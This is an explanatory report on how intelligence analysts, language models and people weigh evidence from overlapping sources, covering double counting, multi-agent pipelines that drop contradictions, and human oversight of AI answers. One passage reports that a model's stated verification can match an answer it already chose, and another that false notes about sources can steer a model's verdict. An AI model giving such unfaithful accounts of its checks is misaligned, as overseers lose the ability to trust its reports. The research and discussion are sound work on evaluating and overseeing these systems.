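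Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser, in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (2015), report that officials' estimates of the probability that bin Laden was in the Abbottabad compound ranged from 30 or 40% to 95%. Michael Morell, the CIA's deputy director, put it at about 60%. He also told President Obama that the circumstantial case that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction had been stronger than the case that bin Laden was in the compound.

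Obama found the range of officials' estimates confusing. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a decision-maker can always reduce such a range to a single probability. For example, a simple average of 40%, 60% and 95% is 65%. Multiplying the odds instead, from a starting point of 50%, would give 95%, but it would double count evidence because the officials had studied largely the same material.

Friedman and Zeckhauser also sensibly suggest that "confidence" should indicate how far the probability might move if new information arrived. Two judgments of 60% may call for different decisions if a photograph next week could settle one of them and nothing is likely to settle the other.

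US forces found bin Laden in the compound on 2 May 2011, but this doesn't prove that the official who said 95% had reasoned better than the one who said 40%. The outcome favours the first estimate by a factor of 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4, which makes it weaker evidence than a single report about the chemical plant. But Obama did know when he ordered the raid that nobody had confirmed bin Laden's presence and that his advisers disagreed widely.

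### What the rules require now

Two directives now govern how American agencies present such judgments. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued both in 2007 and revised them in 2015.

Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for analysis, requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, separate information from assumptions, consider alternatives and explain their uncertainty. It assigns probability ranges to words, so "likely" means 55 to 80%. It also requires analysts to keep a probability and a level of confidence in separate sentences, because readers mix them up. Directive 206, on sourcing, requires citations and descriptions of anything that affects a source's credibility, such as access or motive. Directive 203 strongly encourages a summary of all the sources that identifies which matter most to the main judgments.

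Under these rules, readers of the estimate should have learned that no American had questioned Curveball. They would also have learned from a good summary that the claim about biological weapons depended on him.

Neither directive requires analysts to work out how many independent origins their reports have. The independence that Directive 203 demands is independence from politics. It also allows analysts to base their confidence partly on the quantity of source material, which is reasonable if the sources are separate but dangerous if they repeat one another. An analyst could cite three allied services, describe each accurately and comply with both directives, even if all three had heard the story from the same person. In 2005 the WMD Commission found that analysts often couldn't tell whether a series of CIA reports came from one source or several. The CIA had begun to improve its source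 descriptions a few months earlier, but better descriptions can't identify a source whose name an ally withholds.

Rules also leave room for argument about how much confidence a source deserves. In July 2025 the CIA published a review of the agencies' assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 US election. John Ratcliffe, President Trump's CIA director, had ordered the review. The reviewers focused on the judgment that Vladimir Putin had aspired to help Trump win. The CIA and the FBI had high confidence in this judgment, while the National Security Agency had only moderate confidence. The reviewers found that the judgment depended heavily on a single CIA report. They didn't dispute the report's quality but thought the judgment didn't warrant high confidence. They also objected that the assessment's main text referred readers to a summary of the Steele dossier, a collection of unverified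 claims about Trump, as if it were further support.

The Senate's intelligence committee had reached a different conclusion about the same judgment in a bipartisan 2020 report, which found that the agencies had good reasons for their different confidence levels and had presented them properly. Readers of the public version of the agencies' assessment could see that the confidence levels differed, but not how heavily the judgment relied on one intelligence report.

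### Delegating analysis to AI

Intelligence services are now deciding how much of this work to give to AI. Martin's *AI and expertise*, a 2026 article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes intelligence as a kind of delegation. Policymakers can't attend another government's private meetings or inspect its missiles, so they have others observe and interpret for them. On this view, they have always had to accept conclusions they couldn't check unaided.

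An analyst who has a model do some of the interpreting adds another step between the sources and the conclusion. Defense HUMINT thought that checking Curveball was the analysts' job, but the analysts had no way to question him. Sources could go unchecked in a similar way if an analyst assumes that a model has weighed them when it has only summarised them. Pfaff (2026), in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, warns that analysts may give AI-generated assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative, and that models produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses. Similarly, analysts trusted Curveball's reports partly because they were so detailed.

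AI might also make analysis easier to inspect. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* points out that finished documents usually leave out the alternatives an analyst considered and the biases they allowed for, and proposes that AI tools record these steps in a log that others can search and audit. With such a log, readers in October 2002 could have seen that analysts knew about the wall and had explained it away.

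Speed makes corrections harder. *Spycraft and Intelligence in the AI Era* (2025), also from *Studies in Intelligence*, proposes replacing the traditional sequence of collection, analysis and dissemination with a system in which all three happen at once. In 2002 analysts missed the notice about the fabricator even though it came two months before the first new use of his report. In a continuous system, a false report could be part of dozens of conclusions before anybody wrote the notice. To correct them, someone would need to know which conclusions relied on the report, and in 2005 the American agencies still had no system that electronically tracked the sources behind their finished papers.

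## How well do language models weigh evidence from many sources?

An AI system that combines reports can go wrong because it lacks information about which sources are related, or because it has that information and still weighs the reports badly. The first problem calls for better records and the second for a better model, so an overseer needs to know which one caused the error. Researchers can tell them apart by testing the model on cases where it has all the relevant information and there is an exact right answer.

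### A test with an exact answer

Shao and colleagues based such a test on the set-up described earlier, in which two sources each give three yes-or-no reports and each report has a 65% chance of being right. The correlation between errors from the same source was 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 1. Every prompt listed the six reports with their sources and gave all the numbers needed for an exact calculation, including the correlation.

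Suppose the starting probability is 50% and all six reports say yes. If the reports are independent, the probability rises to 98%. It rises to only 89% at a correlation of 0.3, and 83% at 0.6. At a correlation of 1, each source's second and third reports add nothing to its first, so the correct probability is 78%.

In late October 2026, the researchers tested four current models on 2,976 such cases. Claude Opus 5.5 came within 0.001 of the exact probability in 2,974 of them, and GPT-6.1-Sol in 2,975. In a separate trial with 240 cases, both models gave a new report the right weight and treated a paraphrase almost exactly like a verbatim copy.

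Two cheaper models did much worse. At a correlation of 1, where three agreeing reports are worth only one, Claude Haiku 5.5 weighed them like 2.9 independent reports. GPT-6-Luna gave the evidence a little over a quarter of the weight it should have, and in about half of the cases it returned the starting probability unchanged. Two older open models over-counted even more than Haiku. Qwen2.5-32B weighed three copies like 3.4 independent reports and Gemma 3 27B weighed them like 5.5, so Gemma would have been more accurate if it had treated every copy as new evidence.

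The gap between the models may be partly due to how much reasoning each was allowed to do. Opus and GPT-6.1-Sol could reason before answering, but the researchers switched this off for Haiku and Luna. Haiku could still write out its working as part of the answer. In a follow-up on 998 of the cases, the researchers told Haiku not to do that either, and the number of its answers within 0.001 of the exact value fell from 375 to 75.

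Another follow-up removed the numbers and described the dependence only in words, on a four-step scale. Opus then came within 0.001 of the correct answer in 319 of 998 cases and GPT-6.1-Sol in 435, whereas both had done so in all 998 with the numbers. Nobody could reliably be that exact without the numbers, and many of the misses may have been small. At a correlation of 0.3, for example, Opus weighed three agreeing reports like 1.86 independent ones instead of 1.70, which would give 91% instead of 89% if all six reports said yes. Some of the exact answers were probably easy, however, because the dependence makes no difference when two sources contradict each other equally.

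### Why "count each source once" can backfire

A common remedy for double counting is to tell the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tried a version that told the model to use only each source's earliest report. Opus and GPT-6.1-Sol followed the instruction in every case, and their answers got worse. For example, if six reports from two sources are independent and all say yes, the right answer is 98%, but using only each source's earliest report discards four genuine reports and gives 78%.

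Haiku usually followed the instruction as well, but its answers had been worse to begin with. The table gives each model's typical error in percentage points (the root of the average squared difference from the exact probability):

| Correlation within a source | GPT-6.1-Sol | GPT-6.1-Sol, count once | Haiku 5.5 | Haiku 5.5, count once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0 | 21 | 12 | 21 |
| 0.3 | about 0 | 15 | 14 | 16 |
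| 0.6 | about 0 | 11 | 15 | 11 |
| 1 | about 0 | about 0 | 18 | 3 |

The instruction is right for the bottom row, where it corrected most of Haiku's over-counting. It could not improve GPT-6.1-Sol's results in that row, and it could make them much worse in all the others.

Luna was the oddest case. At a correlation of 0, the instruction called for a different answer from the starting probability in 415 cases, and Luna gave the required answer in only one of them. Yet its typical error fell from 28 points to 25. The instruction seems to have helped by making Luna less likely to repeat the starting probability. Checking whether a model follows an instruction is therefore a poor way to tell whether the instruction helps.

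A gentler note explained that copies add nothing, that separate reports from one source may add something, and that the model should avoid both over- and under-counting. This note did almost no harm to any of the four models, but it helped Haiku far less than the strict rule did when the reports really were copies. Listing the reports under source headings made hardly any difference.

### Testing an instruction before relying on it

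Since the same instruction can help one model and harm another, Shao and colleagues propose testing it on the system that will use it. The tester collects past cases with known outcomes and runs each one twice, with and without the instruction. Each answer gets a *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false. Lower scores are better. The tester adopts the instruction only if it lowers the average score by clearly more than chance would explain and by enough to justify any extra running cost.

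This works even though nobody knows the correct probability in a real case. Call that probability *b*, the model's answer *q* and the outcome *Y*. On average, the Brier score is

$$E[(q-Y)^2] = b(1-b) + (q-b)^2$$

The first term is the part of the score due to chance, which no answer can avoid. It is the same for both runs of a case, so it cancels when the tester subtracts one score from the other, leaving only the difference in how far the two answers were from *b*.

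Luck still makes the result noisy. Suppose the evidence justifies 50% in each case, and the model gives 60% without the instruction and 50% with it. The instruction then improves the average score by 0.01, and the tester needs nearly 400 cases to distinguish that improvement from chance with 95% confidence. If the instruction corrected an error of 20 points instead of 10, about 100 cases would be enough.

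An intelligence service may not have 100 settled cases of the right kind. It could instead follow Shao and colleagues' other suggestion and simulate cases from its own estimates of how reliable and how dependent its sources are. Simulated cases need no known outcomes, but the test is only as good as the estimates. The tester has to repeat either test whenever the model, the prompt or the answer format changes. Even one sentence in a prompt can make a large difference, as Haiku's drop from 375 to 75 shows.

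### Three copies of a lie

Outside the laboratory, models usually get articles, some of which are copies, and seldom get a correlation coefficient. Metales and colleagues tested whether AI judges treat copies as confirmations. They used 80 false claims about invented people, so that the judges had almost no information except the reports. The judges were Llama 3.2 and phi4, from 2024, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, from 2025. All four were well behind the newest models by the time of the study in November 2026.

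The judges accepted the following shares of the lies:

| What the judge saw | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three copies from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three differently worded reports | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three copies from three outlets, with a note that they share one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
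| The same, with a table of origins instead of the note | 42% | 88% | 49% | 1% |

Llama 3.2 and phi4 clearly treated copies of a report as independent confirmation. For Llama 3.2, the number of outlets mattered more than the number of texts, since three copies from one outlet had no more effect than a single report. Flash accepted almost any claim after one report, so copies could add little. The small rise for Gemini 2.5 Pro could be due to chance.

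More copies of a report didn't always make a model more likely to believe it. phi4 accepted 93% of the lies when three copies appeared among seven unrelated reports, but only 50% when all ten reports were identical. Both prompts contained ten reports, so prompt length doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps ten identical texts look suspicious, but the experiment can't show why the rate fell.

A judge that correctly used the note about a shared source would treat the three copies as one report, so its acceptance rate should return to the figure in the first row. None of the four judges did this. Llama 3.2 and phi4 ignored the note, and Flash responded only partly. Gemini 2.5 Pro overreacted and rejected every claim, including true claims about invented people, although it had accepted 64% of the lies based on a single report. Some of this overreaction came from forcing a yes or no answer,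 because when Gemini 2.5 Pro could also answer "unsure", it did so for every claim with the note, which is much more sensible.

A false note that the copies were independent had no significant effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but a note that three differently worded reports were rewrites of one story cut its acceptance rate from 100% to 36%. Somebody could therefore use a false note to stop such a model from accepting a true claim, though it would be hard to make it accept a false claim this way.

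### Recognising a shared origin without allowing for it

Many medical papers partly overlap with earlier ones because they report on the same clinical trial. A later paper may add results for a subgroup or from a longer follow-up, but it doesn't add a second trial. Krishna, Harit and colleagues tested whether language models account for this overlap (*Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, 2026).

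One of their claims was that the drug erenumab reduces the frequency of migraines. GPT-5.5 saw the main report of a trial called STRIVE, a later analysis of STRIVE, and the report of a separate trial called ARISE. It correctly identified ARISE as the independent one ten times out of ten. In separate conversations, the researchers gave it only the main report and the later STRIVE paper and asked for an overall assessment. GPT-5.5 wrongly marked the later paper as independent corroboration five times out of five. The same thing happened with two other treatments, although GPT-5.5 handled exact repeats correctly.

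The researchers showed GPT-5.5 the trial identifiers and told it to combine the evidence by trial. On two further topics, this cut the error from four times in five to none, and the model still gave the independent trials due weight. Two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B, still made the error every time.

Five topics are too few to show how common the problem is, and repeating a question only measures how consistent a model is. The test also relied on a yes-or-no field for "independent corroboration", a phrase GPT-5.5 may have applied more loosely than the researchers did. That explanation fits the result on one topic, where a general statement of how to treat papers from the same study was enough to remove the error. Whatever the cause, a wrong "yes" in that field would still mislead readers.

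The same gap appears with the reliability of sources. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models 500 scenarios in which sources disagreed. Models that were about equally good at recognising the more reliable source differed widely in how much they used that knowledge. When the researchers swapped the sources' track records, some models hardly changed their choices and others reversed them completely. For two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters, adding an explicit principle for weighing the sources raised the effect of reliability on their choices by 39 and 47 percentage points.

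### Rejecting an answer and then using it

A model can also fail to use its own checks. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, ran more than ten million trials on twelve open-weight models, none of them among the strongest available. They measured the probability each model assigned to various answers to a problem. They then showed the model an answer that appeared to come from a tool or a user, and measured how far its own answer moved.

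Under Bayes' rule, a reasoner keeps its earlier odds in full and multiplies them by the new evidence. These models shrank their earlier odds first. On the log-odds scale, their behaviour was roughly

$$\text{log-odds after} = w \times \text{log-odds before} + \text{effect of the proposal}$$

Bayes' rule requires *w* = 1. In the nine models with full arithmetic tests, *w* was between 0.20 and 0.65. At *w* = 0.5, a model that had preferred its own answer to the proposed one by 9 to 1 would behave as if the odds had been only 3 to 1.

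All nine models gave less weight to their own view when a proposal seemed to come from a tool than when it seemed to come from a user. They were also more easily persuaded by a user who wrote that a calculator had shown a number than by one who only said they believed it. Anyone can type that a calculator showed something, so this trust is easy to exploit.

A wrong answer was most persuasive if the model already leaned towards it. Gemma 4 31B accepted its own most common mistake 65% of the time when somebody else proposed it, but accepted comparable wrong answers only 6% of the time. Sources that share a model's mistakes are therefore especially likely to mislead it. Repetition did less harm here than in the experiment with the copied lies. A second message with the same answer added less than the first, and an exact repeat added little. But those repeats all appeared to come from one tool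 rather than from three outlets.

The most striking result came from logic puzzles, in which a solution has to satisfy every condition on a list. Finding a solution can be hard, but a model can check a proposed one just by going through the list. Asked only to check proposals, with room to write out their working, eleven of the twelve models rejected at least 90% of the bad ones, but when asked to solve the puzzle with a bad proposal in view, all twelve adopted it 93% to 100% of the time. One model, Qwen3-32B, rejected every bad proposal when checking and adopted every one when solving.

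The models checked answers and solved problems in separate conversations, so they weren't ignoring a verdict they could already see. More likely, most of them didn't check unless asked. On physics and biology problems, ten of the twelve typically used no more than 33 of the 4,096 tokens (word fragments) available for working. Gemma 4 31B was the exception, and it benefited from doing more working. It adopted wrong answers 45% of the time in the third of cases where it did the least working, and 21% of the time in the third where it did the most.

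Asking for a check during the task might therefore help, but an overseer shouldn't put much trust in the model's own account of that check. Kawada and Kellis found that when they intervened inside a model to change its answer, its stated verdict could then change to match. When an AI system writes that it verified a figure, it may be describing the answer it had already chosen.

### Contradictions that disappear between agents

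When there is too much for one agent to read, a system may divide the documents between several worker agents and have a lead agent combine their findings. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, studied what happens to contradictions on the way. They planted 73 in the files for 11 legal reviews by changing a number, such as a company's revenue, in some documents but not in others. The models then had to write a report on any warning signs in the files. The researchers tested GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, and gave each arrangement about the same budget:

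| Who read the documents | Both numbers read | Contradiction flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 50% | 16% |
| A lead agent, with workers if it wanted them | 63% | 24% |
| Workers only | 69% | 13% |

The workers-only system read the most evidence but flagged the fewest contradictions. Its workers had read both conflicting numbers in 301 cases, but they reported both to the lead in only 106. A worker that sees one revenue figure, and nothing in its files that contradicts it, has no particular reason to report it.

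Even when both numbers reached the lead, it flagged only 17% of the contradictions if the numbers came from different workers, compared with 72% if a single worker had reported both. Perhaps the single worker had often already noticed the contradiction and pointed it out.

Contradictions between distant files may also be harder to spot, whoever reads them. Zhang and colleagues compared the workers-only system with a single agent on the same cases. When different workers had read the two conflicting numbers, the workers-only system flagged 10% of the contradictions and the single agent flagged 19%. When one worker had read both, the workers-only system flagged 34% and the single agent 23%. Splitting the evidence seems to cause much of the problem, but a single agent isn't a good alternative, because it also missed most of the contradictions.

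An overseer who reads only the final report can't tell whether the sources agreed or their disagreements were left out. The CIA had the same problem with Curveball, an Iraqi informant who made false claims about biological weapons.

### What the newest models still get wrong

Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol made almost no errors in weighing evidence when they were given all the numbers. But they followed a bad rule even though the prompt contained everything they needed to see that it was bad. Shao and colleagues scored only the probability, so an objection to the rule wouldn't have counted. If an overseer mistakenly tells such a model that independent witnesses are one source, the model may well treat them as one and give an answer that is far too cautious.

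Without the numbers, the strongest models also have to estimate how dependent the sources are on each other. Better reasoning can improve the estimate, but the reports themselves may not reveal a shared origin. A model can then at best recognise what is missing. Training can help with that, at least in small models. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, tested whether four older open models declined to answer when the documents couldn't support an answer. On a scale where 1 means that a model declines exactly when it should, none scored above 0.43. After they were trained to judge each document before answering, all four scored at least 0.83.

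It is less clear whether the strongest models still count papers from one trial as separate confirmations, or adopt answers they would reject if asked to check them. The experiments that found these errors used GPT-5.5 and various open models, and both errors became less common with clearer instructions or more reasoning, at least in the more capable models. Contradictions between sources are more likely to keep getting lost, because this depends on how people divide the work among agents as well as on the model. Even a capable lead agent can't compare two revenue figures if a worker agent passes on only one.

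## How well do people judge combined evidence, and what helps them?

In experiments, most people count overlapping reports as separate ones, as weaker models do, so an overseer who weighs the evidence personally may miss a model's mistakes. People often stop double-counting when somebody points out the overlap, but paying them more or giving them more practice doesn't help.

### Four computers and one overlap

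Psychologists and economists call this mistake *correlation neglect*. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) measured it with a task that needs only school arithmetic. Volunteers in Bonn guessed a hidden number and earned more for closer guesses. Four equally reliable computers, A to D, each estimated the number. In one round the estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the best guess was their average, 7.75.

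One group saw those four estimates. The other group saw A's estimate and messages from three intermediaries, each of whom had averaged A's estimate with one other computer's, so this group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Everyone in this group knew how the intermediaries worked and had answered test questions about it. They could recover B's estimate by doubling 10.5 and subtracting 12, which gives 9, and do the same for C and D. Averaging the four figures they saw would give 9.88. The median guess was 9.2 in this group and 8 in the first group.

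Averaging the four messages gives computer A five times the weight of each other computer. The result is only as precise as an average of 2.3 independent estimates, although the volunteer had enough information to use all four estimates.

From each person's ten guesses, Enke and Zimmermann estimated that about 14% of people answered almost correctly and about 69% made most of the double-counting error. The remaining 17% were too erratic to classify neatly. The researchers then varied the task, with 46 or 47 people in each version:

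| Version of the task | Median error (100% = full double counting) |
|---|---|
| Overlapping messages | 68% |
| The same, for three times the pay | 65% |
| A hint to think carefully about what the intermediaries do | 9% |
| Advice to work out the average of the computers' estimates | 0% |
| Rounds that alternate between overlapping and separate messages | 2% |
| A simpler version of the task | 0% |

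The hint contained no new information, so most people could do the arithmetic once they thought about the overlap. But the hint was less effective than the medians suggest. The average error afterward was still about 25%, because a minority kept double counting.

Ten rounds of practice did not reduce double counting. Having volunteers trade on their guesses in a market did not reduce it either, even though they learned the true value after every round and those who double counted most earned less.

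People can correct a distortion in a single report, but overlap is harder to notice because it depends on how reports relate to each other. When the intermediaries multiplied their estimates by 1.5, nearly everyone divided by 1.5 to undo it. When a machine added a known amount to each overlapping message, most people subtracted that amount but then double counted what was left.

### One expert in four articles

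Outside the laboratory, people rarely know exactly how much two reports overlap. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, used invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. Two groups read four favourable articles and one unfavourable one. In one group, the favourable articles each cited a different expert, while in the other they all cited the same expert. A comparison group read one article on each side.

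Readers then rated their agreement that the economy would improve, from 0 to 100. The table shows how many points higher the ratings were than in the comparison group, for this experiment and four variations on it:

| What people read | Four separate sources | One source cited four times |
|---|---|---|
| News articles on Japan's economy | +15 | +13 |
| Student essays on a Swedish tax | +12 | +11 |
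| News articles, with a question about the sources before the rating | +14 | +11 |
| News articles, only readers who had called separate sources more believable | +20 | +14 |
| News articles on whether a bear was at a school | +23 | +4 |

In the first four rows, one source had almost as much effect as four, which the researchers call the *illusion of consensus*. Most readers could pick out the sources from a list afterwards, so inattention doesn't explain it. The six-point gap in the fourth row wasn't statistically significant, but each group had only about 40 people, so those readers may still have discounted the repetition a little.

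The economic examples have no exact right answer. If four journalists independently choose the same expert, that is some evidence that the expert is good, so a reader could reasonably give four such articles more weight than one. That defence is weaker for the students, who had been told to cite sources and had no expertise of their own, and it can't apply to Enke and Zimmermann's computers.

Readers understood that four articles about one pupil's bear sighting all depended on what that pupil saw. With an economic forecast, however, they may have assumed that each writer had assessed the argument independently. An overseer is therefore probably less likely to be misled by ten copies of a laboratory result than by ten agencies that endorse one assessment, as the allied intelligence services did with Curveball's story about Iraq.

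How people learn about a correlation also affects whether they use it. Investors usually ignore the correlation between two assets when they read a description of the probabilities, but Weber, Laudenbach and Ungeheuer report in *How to Alleviate Correlation Neglect* that investors took it into account when they drew sample outcomes for both assets together. An overseer might likewise learn more from seeing 20 past cases in which two sources were right or wrong together than from being told that their correlation is 0.6.

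### The analysis of competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer developed the *analysis of competing hypotheses* to help American intelligence analysts weigh evidence better. It is one of the best-known structured techniques for analysis. US law required intelligence agencies to use such techniques after the attacks of September 2001 and the intelligence failure over Iraq.

The analyst lists every plausible hypothesis and all the significant evidence, then draws a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence. The analyst rates each cell from −2 (the item is highly inconsistent with the hypothesis) to 2 (highly consistent), removes items that don't help distinguish the hypotheses, and adds up the *negative* ratings in each column. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks first. The analyst then checks whether a different reading of a few critical items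 would change the ranking, reports the conclusion, and names future signs to watch for.

For the chemical plant, the matrix might look like this:

| Evidence | Banned chemical | Lawful pesticide | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order for the ingredient | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| New exhaust scrubbers | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Trace of the banned chemical in the river | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| Surprise inspection that found nothing | −1 | 1 | 1 |
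| Total of the negative ratings | −1 | −2 | −4 |

The banned chemical ranks first. Suppose the company then issues a press release about the clean inspection and a newspaper reports it. An analyst who adds a row for each document gives the banned chemical two more ratings of −1, which takes its total to −3. The lawful pesticide, still at −2, now ranks first, although nobody has learned anything new about the plant. A careful analyst would merge the three rows, but the scoring does not require it.

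The scoring also ignores supporting evidence. Suppose four items strongly favour one hypothesis and one strongly contradicts it, so it scores −2. A rival hypothesis with a single rating of −1 would rank above it, even though hardly any of the evidence bears on that rival.

This scoring works worst with weak evidence. Each of the five original reports about the plant was three times as probable if the plant was guilty, but 20% of innocent plants would also produce such a report, so an analyst could reasonably call all five consistent with innocence. Guilt and innocence would then both score zero, even though the reports together multiply the odds of guilt by 243. The score also leaves out the prior probability.

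### A test on fifty analysts

In a controlled experiment, 50 British intelligence analysts estimated which of four fictional tribes a detained person belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and what proportion of its members had each of 12 attributes, such as having a job or speaking a certain language. Half of the analysts had just trained in the analysis of competing hypotheses and had to use it. The others used whatever approach they liked.

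The right answers were 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%, assuming that the attributes were independent within each tribe. The analysts did as follows:

| | Own approach | Competing hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in percentage points | 21 | 26 |
| Average total of the four probabilities | 154% | 177% |
| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of the attributes | 0.17 | 0.68 |

Random answers would have an average error of 33 points. The difference in error between the groups could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the method improved accuracy. The analysts failed more clearly on the totals, since their four probabilities should have added up to 100%. When the same analysts only had to judge whether the person came from a friendly or a hostile tribe, their two probabilities added up to nearly 100%.

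The method did help analysts recognise which attributes were useful. But those who recognised this best were barely more accurate than the rest of their group, perhaps because the scoring gave them no sound way to use what they knew.

The two groups also ranked the hypotheses about equally poorly, which weakens the defence that the method is meant to rank hypotheses, not to produce exact probabilities. A better defence is that the test left out much of what the method is for. The experimenters supplied the hypotheses, gave every probability as a number, and told analysts to assume that the detainee was truthful. In real work, analysts have to think of the hypotheses themselves and allow for deception. They also have to show colleagues their reasoning, and a matrix lets a colleague dispute a single cell. So there is a good case for keeping the matrix as a record for an auditor, but not for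 trusting its totals.

Correcting the analysts' answers afterwards with simple arithmetic helped much more. For example, if someone gives the four tribes 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, the total is 120%. Subtracting 5 points from each gives 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%, the closest set that adds up to 100%. This kind of correction cut the average error across all 50 analysts from 23 points to 15. Averaging everyone's corrected answers cut it to 9, and averaging just two or three people's answers achieved most of that gain. Averaging was appropriate here because the analysts had all seen the same evidence.

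The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the corrected individual answers were no more accurate than an uninformed guess of 25% for each tribe, which would have been off by 13.5 points. The average of all 50 was more accurate than that guess, and it also ranked the tribes more accurately than individuals usually did.

Training in forecasting has a smaller but well-tested benefit. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) reports that less than an hour of training improved accuracy, measured by Brier scores, by 6 to 11% in a four-year series of tournaments on world events.

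### Checking an AI's answers

People who oversee an AI usually see its conclusion before they examine the evidence for it. People tend to look for and favour information that fits what they already believe, which psychologists call *confirmation bias*. Overseers who believe that the AI is usually right may therefore look for evidence that supports its conclusion instead of testing it.

In an influential 2022 experiment, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could question a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, re-examined the transcripts. On factual questions, people sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up with the right answer and 5.6 when they got it wrong, and they did best when they sent none.

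Longer conversations may not have caused the errors, since people probably ask more about harder questions. But the pattern fits a simple strategy in which people answer the questions they know and accept the model's answer to the rest. If a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 yes-or-no questions and guesses the rest, their expected score is 70. Say a model gets 75% right, whether or not the person knows the answer. Together they would score 40 plus 75% of the other 60, which is 85. That is better than either would do alone, even though the person has not detected any errors on questions they couldn't already answer. With this strategy, the person would add nothing to a better model that correctly answered every question they knew.

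Recchia and colleagues found no such pattern on questions about long stories that people had no time to read in full. Few people would have already known the answers, so the strategy would have been of little use.

They then ran two experiments of their own. In the smaller one, 192 people answered difficult two-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5, which was right 75% of the time on its own. Half could only question the model, and they were right 69% of the time. The other half also saw the model's arguments for both answers and were right 73% of the time, which wasn't significantly different from the model's accuracy alone.

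In the main experiment, 106 British freelancers each worked through 48 two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first estimate, then read a detailed answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right. They spent about 20 minutes researching each question online and gave a final estimate. Half of them also received six questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

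GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly. People without guidance were right 74% of the time, and people with guidance were right 73% of the time. After about 16 hours of research each, both groups did about as well as if they had accepted all of GPT-4's answers without reading them.

The research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers even when they were wrong, though less so than when they were right. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict GPT-4, and one wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

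Finding no contradiction is some evidence that an answer is right, but how much depends on how good the search was. Suppose a layperson's research would turn up a contradiction for 20% of wrong answers and, by mistake, for 2% of right ones. Finding nothing then has a likelihood ratio of 0.98/0.80, or about 1.2, which should raise confidence from 75% to 79%. Finding a contradiction has a ratio of 0.1 and should lower it to 23%. Over many wrong answers, the large falls outweigh the small rises:

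$$0.8 \times \log_2 1.225 + 0.2 \times \log_2 0.1 \approx -0.43 \text{ bits}$$

The result is never positive, whatever percentages we choose. On average, people who weigh their findings correctly should therefore lose confidence in wrong answers, measured in log-odds, or stay equally confident, but the freelancers became more confident. There were only 12 wrong answers, and misleading web pages may have supported some of them, but the participants' explanations suggest that they gave too much weight to searches that found nothing.

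### When guidance makes people worse

The six questions may have made the search worse rather than better. In the first wave of 67 people, those with guidance got 72% right and those without it 74%, a statistically significant difference. In the second wave of 39, the guided group was slightly ahead, and over both waves the difference in the number of right answers could be due to chance. A preplanned secondary analysis found a small harm. The odds that people gave to the right answer rose about 2.7-fold with guidance and 3.2-fold without it.

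The questions were often poor. For the 12 wrong answers, experts judged that only 39% of the questions were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer, and only 55% of those that GPT-4 had marked as high priority. Some people worked through the list, found that everything agreed with GPT-4, and concluded that its answer must be right.

Recchia and colleagues tested laypeople on difficult subjects with a model from 2023, and they don't claim that stronger forms of help would fail too. Experts might do better. But a more accurate model makes the overseer's job harder in one respect. If it is wrong once in 50 answers instead of once in four, accepting every answer will almost always seem to work, and the overseer will get little practice at finding errors.

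Other research suggests that adding a person doesn't reliably improve an AI's decisions. Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. They did worse at making decisions but better at creating content. People tended to improve the result when they were better than the AI at the task, and to worsen it when the AI was better.

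### What to give the overseer and what to give a tool

People can judge parts of a combined conclusion well. The analysts recognised useful evidence once they had to consider it item by item, and most volunteers in Bonn corrected for an overlap after a hint. An overseer can reasonably be asked how much one report matters, or whether two reports that a system has linked depend on the same witness.

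Software should multiply the odds and make probabilities add up. It should also recalculate a conclusion when a report turns out to be false, because people find it hard to forget a good story. *Learning From False Stories* (Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann, 2026) reports experiments in which false numbers had little or no effect on people's beliefs, but false stories kept a substantial influence. Suppose the former employee of the chemical plant admits to inventing the statement. If the satellite image and the river sample are independent and there is no other evidence, software can remove the statement and return a probability of 50%. An inspector who remembers a vivid account of night shifts and hidden drums may stay closer to the earlier 75%.

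Overseers also need help accounting for evidence they haven't seen. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke studied news that reaches people selectively and found that a substantial share of participants considered only the information in front of them. A tool could list the searches a system ran, the documents it left out and the results that counted against its conclusion.

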